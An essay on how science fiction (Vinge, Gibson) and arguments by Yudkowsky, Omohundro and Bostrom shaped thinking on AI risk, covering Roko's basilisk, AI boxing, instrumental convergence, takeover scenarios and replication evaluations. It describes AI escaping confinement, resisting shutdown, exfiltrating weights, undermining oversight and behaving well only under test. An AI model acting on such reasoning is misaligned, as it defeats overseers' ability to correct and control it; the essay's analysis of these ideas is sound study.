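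The reply from Newcomb's problem works only if the predictor is good. In Roko's argument the AI is the player, and the predictor is us. Let h₁ be the share of people who help if the AI really will punish, h₀ the share who help if it won't, V the value to the AI of everyone's help, and C the cost of punishing. The policy of punishing gains the AI

(h₁ − h₀) × V − C.

Nobody in 2010 could examine the program of a machine that didn't exist, so people's fears were the same whether or not it would punish them. This makes h₁ equal to h₀, so punishing people would only leave the AI worse off. It might benefit from people's fear, but it would do so without punishing anyone. Yudkowsky rejected the argument on similar grounds, saying that this kind of blackmail would require knowledge of the future machine that humans do not have.

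Even if people could predict the AI well, they could refuse to give in to threats, and if the AI knew that they would refuse, it would have no reason to threaten them. Yudkowsky's theory supports refusing as readily as it supports threatening, since both are policies that the other side can predict.

The argument also resembles Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. Both have the same weakness, since for every machine that would punish people for not helping, someone can imagine another that would punish them for helping. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the blogger Ziz LaSota was preoccupied with the basilisk and had written that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she "persisted in trying to save the world". This is the reverse of Roko's threat, and there is no evidence for either machine.

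Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for five years. His reasons were that Roko had mentioned someone who was having nightmares about the idea, and that someone might later find a version of the argument that worked. The ban probably made the basilisk famous, but it is much harder to show that many people believed in it. Gwern, a regular user, wrote that only a few members seemed to take it very seriously, and found it funny that everybody could describe exactly how it affected its victims without knowing any.

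## Vinge's programs in the network and his singularity essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky chose his life's work after opening a book by Vernor Vinge, more than a decade before he deleted Roko's post. Vinge (1944–2024) was a computer scientist who also wrote science fiction. Two of his best-known stories, "True Names" and *A Fire Upon the Deep*, are about programs that take over networks. In 1993 he published an essay on what he called the Singularity, the point after which smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable to us.

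### The Mailman

Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981) takes place in a United States whose government has handed much of its planning to computers. Skilled hackers called warlocks meet in a shared imaginary world, the Other Plane, which they enter through electrodes on their scalps. They hide their legal identities, or true names, even from one another. Federal agents discover that the warlock Mr. Slippery is a novelist called Roger Pollack. They tell him to help them find another warlock, the Mailman, or lose his licence to use a computer, which would make him almost unemployable.

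The Mailman has been rewriting the programs that allocate the government's money and interpret its laws. The agents know this only because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and those records didn't match the computers' decisions. Investigators could check only the older departments, where about 30 per cent of the programs showed tampering. The armed forces were safe because they ran their own systems. Officials in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" also face several odd results, but they have no independent records to compare with the Machines' figures.

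The Mailman usually takes a day or two to answer messages. Erythrina, the most skilled of the warlocks, works out that its ordinary programs react at once, while whoever is behind them needs at least an hour to reply. She suspects an alien in the asteroid belt. A one-hour delay fits her theory well, since a signal travels about 540 million kilometres in half an hour, or 3.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

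The Mailman is in fact a program on Earth that needs hours of computing for a few seconds of conscious thought. It has been running for several years but has been conscious for only 15 or 20 hours. If "several" means three, it thinks about 1,500 times more slowly than a person.

Erythrina traces the program to a project at the National Security Agency (NSA) ten years earlier. To automate the protection of computer systems, a team there wrote a small core program that would live inside a larger system and slowly become more powerful and more aware, regardless of its operators' policies or mistakes. The managers cancelled the project because it was expensive and because it reminded them of Frankenstein or threatened their own power. Erythrina guesses that somebody carelessly left a copy behind. The copy then protected the system from everyone, including its owners, which she says is just what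 its designers had asked for. A program that has to keep working despite its operators' mistakes will treat an order to stop as another mistake if it can't tell mistakes from corrections.

Pollack and Erythrina destroy the Mailman after briefly seizing enough computing power to become more than human. Months later, another warlock notices similar activity. Pollack fears that Erythrina has kept some of the power, and he takes a gun to her apartment in Rhode Island. Erythrina turns out to be Debby Charteris, a frail old woman who has had a stroke and sometimes loses her train of thought. She has adapted the Mailman's core program to accept a human personality, and she transfers a little more of herself each time she enters the Other Plane. When her body dies, she expects to live on in the network, running as slowly as the Mailman did until she can design faster processors. She tells Pollack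 that he could probably still stop her, and he chooses not to.

The ending is tender, but it leaves one man, Pollack, to decide for everybody. Charteris feeds the government's listening devices a false conversation, so no one else can object. Pollack also has poor evidence that she is not a monster. On the way to her door he reasoned that she could not be one if she let him live, but a patient monster with nothing to fear from him might also have let him live. He reflects that every race must reach a point where its future depends on the goodwill of one or two people, and thanks God that it was her and not the Mailman.

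### A prisoner that hires its rescuers

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), everybody knows that the AI Wintermute exists, whereas the managers in "True Names" think they have got rid of their program. Investigators called the Turing police enforce a legal limit on Wintermute's intelligence. Wintermute wants to merge with its twin, Neuromancer, an AI owned by the same rich family, which would make it far more intelligent than the law allows. It can't do this alone, because the last lock needs a spoken password that its makers designed it never to know.

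So Wintermute recruits people. It rebuilds the mind of a ruined soldier, who acts as its front man. Through him, it pays surgeons to repair the damaged nerves of a hacker named Case and to leave sacs of poison in Case's arteries so that he'll finish the job. When the Turing police arrest Case, Wintermute kills them. Case's team then breaks through the remaining defences, a member of the family speaks the password, and the twins merge into a mind that fills the whole network. The new mind makes no demands on humanity, and tells Case that it has found another of its kind in signals from Alpha Centauri.

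Wintermute never has to persuade its guards, because it can reach outsiders who will work for money or out of fear, most of whom don't know what they are working for. In Gibson's novel, the limit on the machine's intelligence fails because nobody also limited its access to money and telephones.

The transhumanist writer Max More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, calls "True Names" a tremendous influence on Gibson, and SciFi Mind reports that people regard it as the inspiration for his cyberspace, the virtual world where Case works. Neither source quotes Gibson. He first used "cyberspace" in "Burning Chrome", a story published in 1982, a year after Vinge's novella, so the dates allow for influence but don't establish it.

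### *A Fire Upon the Deep*

In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), people release a superintelligence by following instructions they find in an archive. Researchers from the human civilisation Straumli Realm set up a laboratory beside the archive, which has been buried for five billion years, according to SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* explains that to reach each deeper level, they have to build the machines and write the programs that the archive specifies. They hope for treasure, and they believe they can isolate or switch off anything dangerous. One of the things they build is the superintelligence, called the Blight, which treats lesser minds as material.

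In von Neumann's terms, the archive holds the description and the researchers act as the constructor. A description does nothing until somebody builds from it, so for a long time the researchers could have stopped the Blight by leaving the archive.

Once running, the Blight spreads along ordinary communication channels. It takes over the computers that receive its messages, then the authorities who depend on those computers, and it can also control living people directly. Its most alarming victims are the Skroderiders, plantlike traders who travel on mechanical carts. Their ancestors received the carts as a gift billions of years ago. The design lets the Blight take control of the riders, which nobody had suspected because the carts had worked for so long.

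Human characters survive in this story because of a peculiar law of nature. In Vinge's galaxy, how well anything can think depends on where it is. EBSCO describes the regions as nested shells:

| Region, from the centre outwards | What is possible there |
|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Not even thought |
| Slow Zone | Human-level minds; nothing travels faster than light |
| Beyond | Faster-than-light travel and much cleverer machines |
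| Transcend | Godlike minds called Powers |

Earth lies in the Slow Zone. According to Strange Horizons, lesser minds can't understand most of the Powers' concerns, and a Power that maliciously turns on the rest of the galaxy is called a Perversion.

Vinge needed this device because he believed his own theory that superhuman minds were coming soon. If he was right, a novelist couldn't describe the world they would make, and any future with human heroes would look out of date. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, a tribute from 2024, describes his novels as a series of solutions to this problem. Confining the Powers to the edge of the galaxy let Vinge write about everywhere else. Macmillan's page on the novel calls the result "a describable universe within which stories can be told". *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) had avoided the problem by skipping forward in time. As SF Encyclopedia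 notes, its characters are in suspended animation during the crucial period, so Vinge doesn't have to describe it.

The zones also provide a way to shut the Blight down. The process that releases the Blight also produces a countermeasure, and a small crew carries the key to it towards the centre of the galaxy, where their pursuers' machines work badly. When they activate it, the Slow Zone surges outwards over the Blight's territory, and neither the Blight nor any other advanced machine there can think any longer. Countless civilisations that relied on such machines collapse or die. Shutting down a whole network to remove one program has the same drawback on a much smaller scale. Engineers can't use geography in this way, because real computers work equally well everywhere.

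### The argument of 1993

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA sponsored. He argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones, and he saw four ways it could happen:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman mind.
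3. People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The second route resembles Clarke's telephone network, but Vinge included the users, so his network starts out with millions of parts that can already think. He gave the example of Usenet, a system of online discussion groups whose members helped one another keep their computers running. He thought the third route was probably easier than building an AI from scratch. He had also hoped it would be safer, but he came to doubt this because evolution has made people treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

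Vinge quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion to explain why progress would then run away. He kept Good's condition that the ultraintelligent machine be docile, but cut the sentence in which Good recommended taking science fiction seriously. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

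Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which the usual rules stop working. He didn't mean that anything becomes infinite. In a 1997 interview that More reprints, he compared people after the singularity to a goldfish in the modern world. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, someone could explain that world to him in a day or two, but the goldfish would never understand it.

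Vinge says that nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do, yet he also predicts that they won't be tools and won't stay locked up. The essay *Vico's Singularity*, from Programmable Mutter, brings in the philosopher Giambattista Vico's much older idea that people can understand whatever they have made. A trained AI model is a hard case for this idea, because its designers chose the training process but not the individual weights, and they often can't say what a given weight does. If the behaviour of superhuman minds is unknowable, neither Vinge nor the builders can be sure whether such minds would be dangerous. That uncertainty is a bigger problem for the builders, because they are proposing to switch the machine on.

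Vinge also thought prevention was hopeless. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large military or commercial advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else achieves it first. This argument is strong when rivals can work cheaply and in secret, but weaker if the work needs rare and conspicuous equipment, because governments could then watch one another and might agree to hold back.

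### Can people lock up a faster mind?

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superintelligent machines with physical barriers and rules so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He compared a confined machine to a person locked at home with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the person could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

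The numbers in this thought experiment are stranger than they first look. If the prisoner thinks k times faster than the guards, then

time inside = k × time outside.

When k is a million, five years for the prisoner take 2 minutes and 38 seconds for the guard. A guard who reads 240 words a minute can read about 630 words in that time, so the prisoner has years to perfect its advice but must free itself with little more than a page of text. If it asks a question and the guard takes ten seconds to answer, the prisoner waits nearly four months.

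Speed therefore helps the prisoner prepare an argument, but not find out how the guards respond to it. Vinge's prisoner is human and already understands other humans. A machine might have to learn about its guards at their pace, unless it had studied people beforehand. Today's language models have, in a sense, done that by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. This strengthens Vinge's case in a way he didn't mention.

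Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would ever produce a human insight. By the same reasoning, a fast prisoner may never think of the idea it needs to escape. He thought the more important case was "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. The story of the locked house does little to illustrate this case, since readers can't imagine how such a prisoner would think.

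The guards also have to act on the advice. Some advice is safe to use because people can check it fully. A simple program can verify each step of a mathematical proof, however clever its author. But a new drug or computer chip might do something that its users don't discover until later. Guards who accepted only advice they could check would be much safer, but they would lose much of what they built the machine for. Vinge similarly thought that rules like Asimov's, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine clearly less capable than its rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

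Vinge's guards are unusually passive, though. The machine gets its years of planning because they leave it running while they think, but they could pause it after every answer. They could also divide the work so that the people who read its advice can't open the door. These precautions take time and money, and a company racing its competitors might drop them. The passage gives good reasons to expect confinement to be expensive and tempting to abandon, but it doesn't show that confinement is impossible.

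Vinge's fiction suggests that speed isn't essential to the argument. The Mailman thinks far more slowly than its victims, yet it gets a warlock to work for it and arranges a coup in Venezuela. The researchers in *A Fire Upon the Deep* release the Blight because they want what the archive offers. In both stories, the machines gain power mainly because people are greedy or careless.

### The forecast

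Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising intelligent machines for thirty years, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. In the essay's abstract he was bolder and said the technology would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in March 2023. He repeated nearly the same range in the 1997 interview but added that he didn't consider the event certain. In notes for a 2005 talk, he called the Singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters".

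He based the dates largely on the steady growth of computing power. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the human brain's power, while others suspected they might have only a ten-billionth. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the first gap would close in about 15 years and the second in about 50. Computers would then match the brain's power somewhere between 2007 and 2042, a range that extends well past Vinge's window.

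He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could manage the complexity of designing it. Something similar happened in about 2005, when the clock speed of single processors stopped rising quickly. But manufacturers put many processors to work side by side, which suits neural networks very well.

As of October 2026, the forecast has four years left. Vinge was right that the event would not happen before 2005. Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task. No publicly known machine does, but AI systems now do some skilled work better than most people. Vinge had predicted that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs as the event approached. Mark Pesce, a specialist in virtual worlds, thinks this is happening. He writes in *Peri-Singular* that programmers are grieving as machines outperform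 them, and that copywriters were displaced in 2025.

Pesce had discussed the essay with Vinge over dinner about six years after it appeared. He argued that even the fastest changes take time for those living through them, and Vinge roared back that Pesce was a "GRADUALIST!" Their disagreement makes the forecast hard to judge. The date will be obvious if one machine suddenly surpasses everybody at everything. But Vinge never specified which abilities count, so if machines overtake people at programming one year and at law a few years later, people could argue about the date indefinitely.

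### Vinge's readers

Vinge's careers as a novelist and a computer scientist overlapped a good deal. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) describes how he wrote a mathematics thesis and then taught computer science at San Diego State University, where the subject became the focus of his academic work. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge says that about a quarter of the manuscript consisted of comments to himself, which he marked so that they wouldn't print and searched with grep, a programmer's tool. His 1993 essay also draws openly on fiction. Nine of the thirty works in its list of sources are novels or stories, including "True Names", and the others include papers on neurons and robots.

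Yudkowsky gave the clearest account of how reading Vinge could affect someone in a September 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He recalls borrowing "True Names" from the library and reading on page 47 that superhuman minds would bring history to "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. Within months he published an essay on the Singularity.

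Yudkowsky's account is the strongest kind of testimony to influence, because he names the book, the page and the decision. But the sentence that changed his plans seems to come from an argument in Vinge's commentary on his stories, not from the novella about Mr. Slippery. Yudkowsky's message begins with a quotation from the foreword to *True Names and Other Dangers*, the 1987 collection that contains the novella.

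Vinge also made Yudkowsky hopeful about superintelligence. At first Yudkowsky was sure that "the Powers will be ethical" and would therefore upgrade him into one of them. "Powers" is Vinge's name for godlike minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In a later essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had assumed superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality". By September 1998 he accepted that ethical Powers might still take people apart for their atoms, but he wanted to press ahead regardless.

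In *Raised in Technophilia*, however, Yudkowsky traces his first real alarm to a debate about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts claimed that defending against tiny self-copying machines would be easy. He concluded that people should build AI quickly, before anyone could build those machines. He later abandoned that plan and began warning about AI. He declines to blame science fiction for his early optimism, but he remembers ignoring the dangers in the novels he read because the victims were usually minor characters.

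Other readers took different things from Vinge. More read "True Names" in 1987 and later reprinted the 1993 essay in a collection on transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. In January 1995, someone on the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members wanted to protect privacy with encryption, was looking for the out-of-print novella and asked whether Vinge had written anything else about cryptography or anonymity (*Re: True Names*). He was more interested in the warlocks' secret identities than in the Mailman. A 2001 edition, *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier*, added nine essays on the story's significance for computing. These examples are evidence that Vinge reached technical people, but not that he made them fear losing control of AI.

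Language models have led some people to reread Vinge. Noahpinion notes that AIs in "True Names" can hijack almost any computer they are allowed to communicate with. A security expert in the 2000s would have found this comically ignorant, according to Noahpinion, but it looks less silly now that language models help write so much of the world's software. Noahpinion also thinks *Rainbows End* (2006), in which an AI emerges from the Internet, anticipated language models. That comparison is looser, because companies build these models deliberately, using the Internet as the source of much of the training text.

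Vinge's predictions about conversation have proved less accurate. Pollack believes that no simulator could fool him for long, because they all become repetitive, and that a program with a real mind would need too much computing to answer at once. The Mailman is believable because it replies slowly. Current models reply fluently within seconds, and people still disagree about whether they have minds.

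The Focused in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) may be a closer match, although they are human. Their owners use a managed infection to fix their attention on one speciality, then make them translate, program and analyse data. The Focused work tirelessly and often brilliantly, but they can become absorbed in the wrong problem or produce confident nonsense. The owners run a whole society on work they can't do themselves and can't always check.

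## How writers on AI risk have used these stories

Most of the machines in these stories have motives that readers recognise. P-1 fears removal, Skynet defends itself, and the Mailman guards a computer system against its owners. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that a machine could be dangerous without any such motive. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that unless its designers were very careful, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and steal resources.

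### An escape without malice

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument between them. In the case of the chess robot, it goes like this:

1. The robot has a goal, winning as many games as possible, and does whatever it expects will serve that goal best.
2. It will win no more games if somebody switches it off, so staying on serves the goal.
3. A copy with the same goal would keep winning games if the original were destroyed, so making copies serves the goal too.
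4. More computers, energy and money would help it win more games.
5. People could switch it off, and they own most of the computers, energy and money.
6. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care what people want.

The robot therefore has a reason to resist its owners, spread to other machines and take what it can, even though it has nothing against anyone. The same reasoning applies to a machine that calculates the digits of pi. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost any purpose. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, the young Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that a machine would become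 kind just by becoming clever.

Fiction already contained much of this. Asimov's Machines protect themselves because humanity depends on them, and Colossus resists its builders because it means to keep the peace. Each author worked out what one particular goal would lead a machine to do, but fiction had not extended that reasoning to nearly all goals. Novelists have little use for the generalization, since a plot needs only one machine with one purpose. It matters a great deal to engineers because it implies that choosing a harmless purpose for a machine is no protection.

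Neither man says he learned the argument from stories. Omohundro's talk mentions no novels or films, and he takes his main tools from economics. Bostrom uses science fiction as an example of a mistake, quoting Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if an alien would be attracted to the same women as the artist. Bostrom thinks people make the same mistake when they expect a machine to have human passions.

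His treatment of copying also differs from most of the fiction. He argues that a program that can make exact duplicates of itself has little reason to protect any one of them, so preserving its goal matters more than preserving a particular body. Copying also lets a machine gather resources with little effort. Once it can build a self-reproducing spaceship, known as a von Neumann probe, it needs only one successful launch, and the probe's descendants can gather the resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how much the machine gathers. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it values.

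A little arithmetic brings out what the argument depends on. Let N be the number of games the robot expects to win if it stays on, p the amount by which resisting lowers its chance of being switched off, and c the cost of resisting, measured in games. Resisting is worthwhile if

p × N > c.

A robot that expects to win 10,000 more games should give up as many as 100 of them to lower the risk by one percentage point. If it also cares about people, the harm it would do to them is a further cost, H, and the condition becomes

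p × N > c + H.

Omohundro's chess robot has an H of zero. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such tendencies drives and said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A large enough H would counteract them.

The calculation also assumes that the machine's preferences are consistent enough for it to maximise anything. Omohundro defended this assumption with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so pays to travel in circles. He expected a self-improving machine to find and remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent gains little by removing them if it never meets anyone who would exploit them. He also disliked the word "drive", because filing a tax return helps people with many different goals without anyone having a drive to do it.

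### How much power would a machine want?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows from this. He says money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the notation above, his H is large. To support the fear of catastrophe, he argues, someone must show that many kinds of machine would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, which is much harder than showing that power would be useful to them.

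Thorstad doubts that real systems will have an H near zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine with the goal of curing cancer quickly, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine would follow its orders absurdly literally, but it is weak evidence about how a model would act, since a model can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else when it has a task to finish.

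Thorstad is more persuasive about attempts to prove the thesis mathematically. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems according to which most goals favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, a machine can end up in any of 100 states, one of which is being off. If the states have different values, assigned at random, being off is best only 1 per cent of the time. Thorstad then replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and there are 99 others, the best state is in Dreamland about 91 per cent of the time.

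Counting states probably reveals little about what a machine will want, because training doesn't assign values at random. If it revealed more, engineers could make almost any machine safe by offering it sheep to count, which is far less plausible. This doesn't weaken Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. He starts from a goal the machine already has and asks what would serve it, so he doesn't need to count states.

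In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because it is not always possible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but those agents would be very dangerous to test.

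### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky wanted people to judge such arguments without thinking of films. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. In an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he explained it and complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

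Yudkowsky objects that a story follows a single path through the future, which the author chose because it makes a good story. A novelist has to choose specific details even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". He parodies a story that keeps the uncertainty, with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. Readers treat the author's choices as things that happened. He notes that nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, yet people ask whether AI didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet.

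He also argues that stories make people skip most of the work of narrowing down possible futures. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so if there were, for example, 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures, singling out one would take 100 bits. After 98 bits, four would remain, and it would make sense to consider each one individually. Someone who begins by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked out one possibility without any of those 98 bits.

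Yudkowsky admits he made the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has such a link and doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

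People who dismiss the danger can't use fiction as evidence any more than people who warn of it can. The silliness of Skynet is not evidence that machines won't attack us. Eden complains that some critics attack film plots as if they were scientific hypotheses, and have even attributed those plots to writers who had tried to distance themselves from them.

### Why the same writers tell stories

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a story without characters, in which people build an AI that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The AI then prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, perhaps spreading over the internet to gain hardware and knowledge. It acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom offered the details as illustrations and expected a real superintelligence to find a better plan.

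*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 could probably copy itself to other computers and survive there if it escaped. Agent-2 never escapes, but Chinese spies steal its weights, taking two terabytes through 25 servers, according to Knowt's study notes on the scenario. OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of the next model, Agent-3, on its own machines. A later model, Agent-4, undermines the company's oversight and prepares to shape its successor.

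P-1 had to break into every computer it used, whereas OpenBrain pays for Agent-3's copies because they do useful work. In the ending where the race continues, the American AI also makes a deal with its Chinese rival, and a joint successor replaces them both. This closely resembles the alliance between Colossus and Guardian, but the idea could have come from the rivalry between the two countries rather than from Jones's novel.

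*AI 2027* also gives machines "drives", but says they come from training. A model that understands its task is more likely to complete it, so training strengthens a tendency to seek a clear understanding. Training could also strengthen a tendency to present results in the best possible light. A model could pick up such habits without reasoning about them, unlike Omohundro's robot, which works out that it needs to survive. Researchers can look for these habits in existing models, which makes this account easier to test than Omohundro's.

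The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, is a story about an AI called Sable. Its plot is closer to *The Adolescence of P-1*. Sable gets its weights out of the company that made it and runs copies of itself elsewhere. The copies acquire money and human helpers, and eventually release an engineered disease that leaves the survivors more dependent on AI.

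Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim events will happen this way. They say an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. This use of the story is consistent with the 2007 essay, because the story leaves the evidence to the book's other chapters. But the essay also warned that a film can distort people's judgement even when they know it is fiction, and a vivid story about Sable could do the same.

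The claims made for *AI 2027* are stronger. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *AI 2027*, concede that "much of this is guesswork", but say that they based it on background research, interviews with experts and the extrapolation of trends. Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe the scenario as "something like our mode". The mode is the single most likely outcome, which can still be very unlikely. Suppose that a story has ten turning points and that at each one the author correctly picks an option with a 60 per cent chance, given everything before it. The chance that the whole story comes true is

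0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 1 in 165. A reader who remembers the plot and forgets this will be far too confident.

The two also cite Daniel Kokotajlo's track record. In 2021 he wrote a similar scenario that anticipated the rise of chatbots, limits on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This is better evidence than a novel can usually offer, because his predictions could have failed. It supports his judgement about the industry more than his judgement about Agent-4's motives, since none of those predictions was about whether a model would plot against its makers.

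Scenarios are a good answer to people who say they can't imagine how a program could hurt anyone, because one feasible route is enough. They can't show that the route is likely, and writing more of them doesn't help. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped to refine, begins with a four-way race in 2027. It gives readers another possibility, but no reason to consider the earlier scenario more probable.

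### From plot to test

Researchers found self-replication the easiest part of these plots to test. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it explained in a safety report that the best plans for most objectives involve gaining power, which is Bostrom's convergence thesis in brief. For this reason, it had asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, to examine whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. The report is documentary evidence that Bostrom's argument led to the test, but there is no such evidence for the novels.

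The centre's testing team, which later became the organisation METR, called this ability autonomous replication and adaptation, and broke it down into tasks that a program would have to complete to survive on its own. In April 2025 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a larger set of tests in four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on another computer, and staying there. The tasks include paying for a server and passing identity checks. Novelists mostly left out these practical steps, though Benford's VIRUS had to charge its computing time to somebody.

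Companies have since given replication less weight. Anthropic's first safety policy, of September 2023, used it as one sign that a model needed stronger safeguards, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a threshold for a model that could run copies of itself on hardware it had rented. Anthropic replaced its replication test with other measures of autonomy in October 2024. Google DeepMind dropped its threshold in February 2025 and added one for "instrumental reasoning", a term close to Bostrom's vocabulary. In April 2025 OpenAI put replication on a list of abilities to study further. Replication remains in the European Union's code of practice, and the first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, listed it among the abilities that could help a system escape control.

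These tests usually measure whether a model can copy itself when told to, but the convergence argument is about whether it would do so unasked. According to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour may be as weak a sign of safety as P-1's silence was.

### The charge of science fiction

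Some scholars think this whole field is science fiction presented in mathematical form. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). They found bold claims with little support, and many papers that treated AI as a rival to humans or defined it by consciousness and feeling. One paper supposed that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". That idea comes from fiction, and the convergence argument was meant to avoid relying on it. But the review covers only journal articles from two databases, so it leaves out the books and online scenarios that have shaped much of the debate.

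In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues that science fiction makes certain ideas attractive to engineers whether or not they are sound. He objects that Bostrom's book describes what a superintelligence might do without explaining how one would arise. That complaint is reasonable, but he is less fair when he says that writers like Bostrom expect machines to dominate because evolution made animals that way, and that no program would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom begins his 2012 paper by rejecting the comparison with evolved creatures, and he treats power only as a means to other goals.

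The critics also ask who benefits. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people don't recognise as fiction because scientists and engineers present them. He argues that promises about the distant future are especially useful for raising money because no investor can check them yet. He also argues that talk of saving humanity lets investors present huge gambles as a moral duty. Other critics say fear of a future machine draws attention away from present harms, such as biased policing and the power of a few large companies. Bareis and colleagues borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

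Companies can profit from a reputation for building something terrifyingly powerful, but fear of AI can also work against their interests. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. MIRI's manifesto calls for a halt to AI development or strict international control, which would ruin many of the companies that the fear supposedly serves. The investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto calls for faster development and associates his opponents with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. The third, from the Distributed AI Research Institute, puts marginalised communities first and defends their right to refuse harmful technology. With only one text for each camp, the comparison can't show how common these views are, but it shows that an investor can find the science-fiction label useful too.

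The usual reply to the critics is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. If Omohundro had taken every step of his argument from a novel, the argument would be just as good or bad. Readers can check each step of an argument like his, so its origins matter much less than those of a judgement they have to take on trust, such as the probability of a takeover, which a lifetime of films may have influenced.

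To show that the argument is science fiction, critics would therefore need to find a step in it that has no support outside stories. The best candidates are the first step, that a trained model pursues a goal consistently, and the last, that it doesn't care about people enough to hold back. To show that the argument serves companies, critics would need evidence that companies' warnings vary with their interests, for example that companies tone them down whenever a costly law is close to passing. Even that evidence would explain only why companies repeat the argument.

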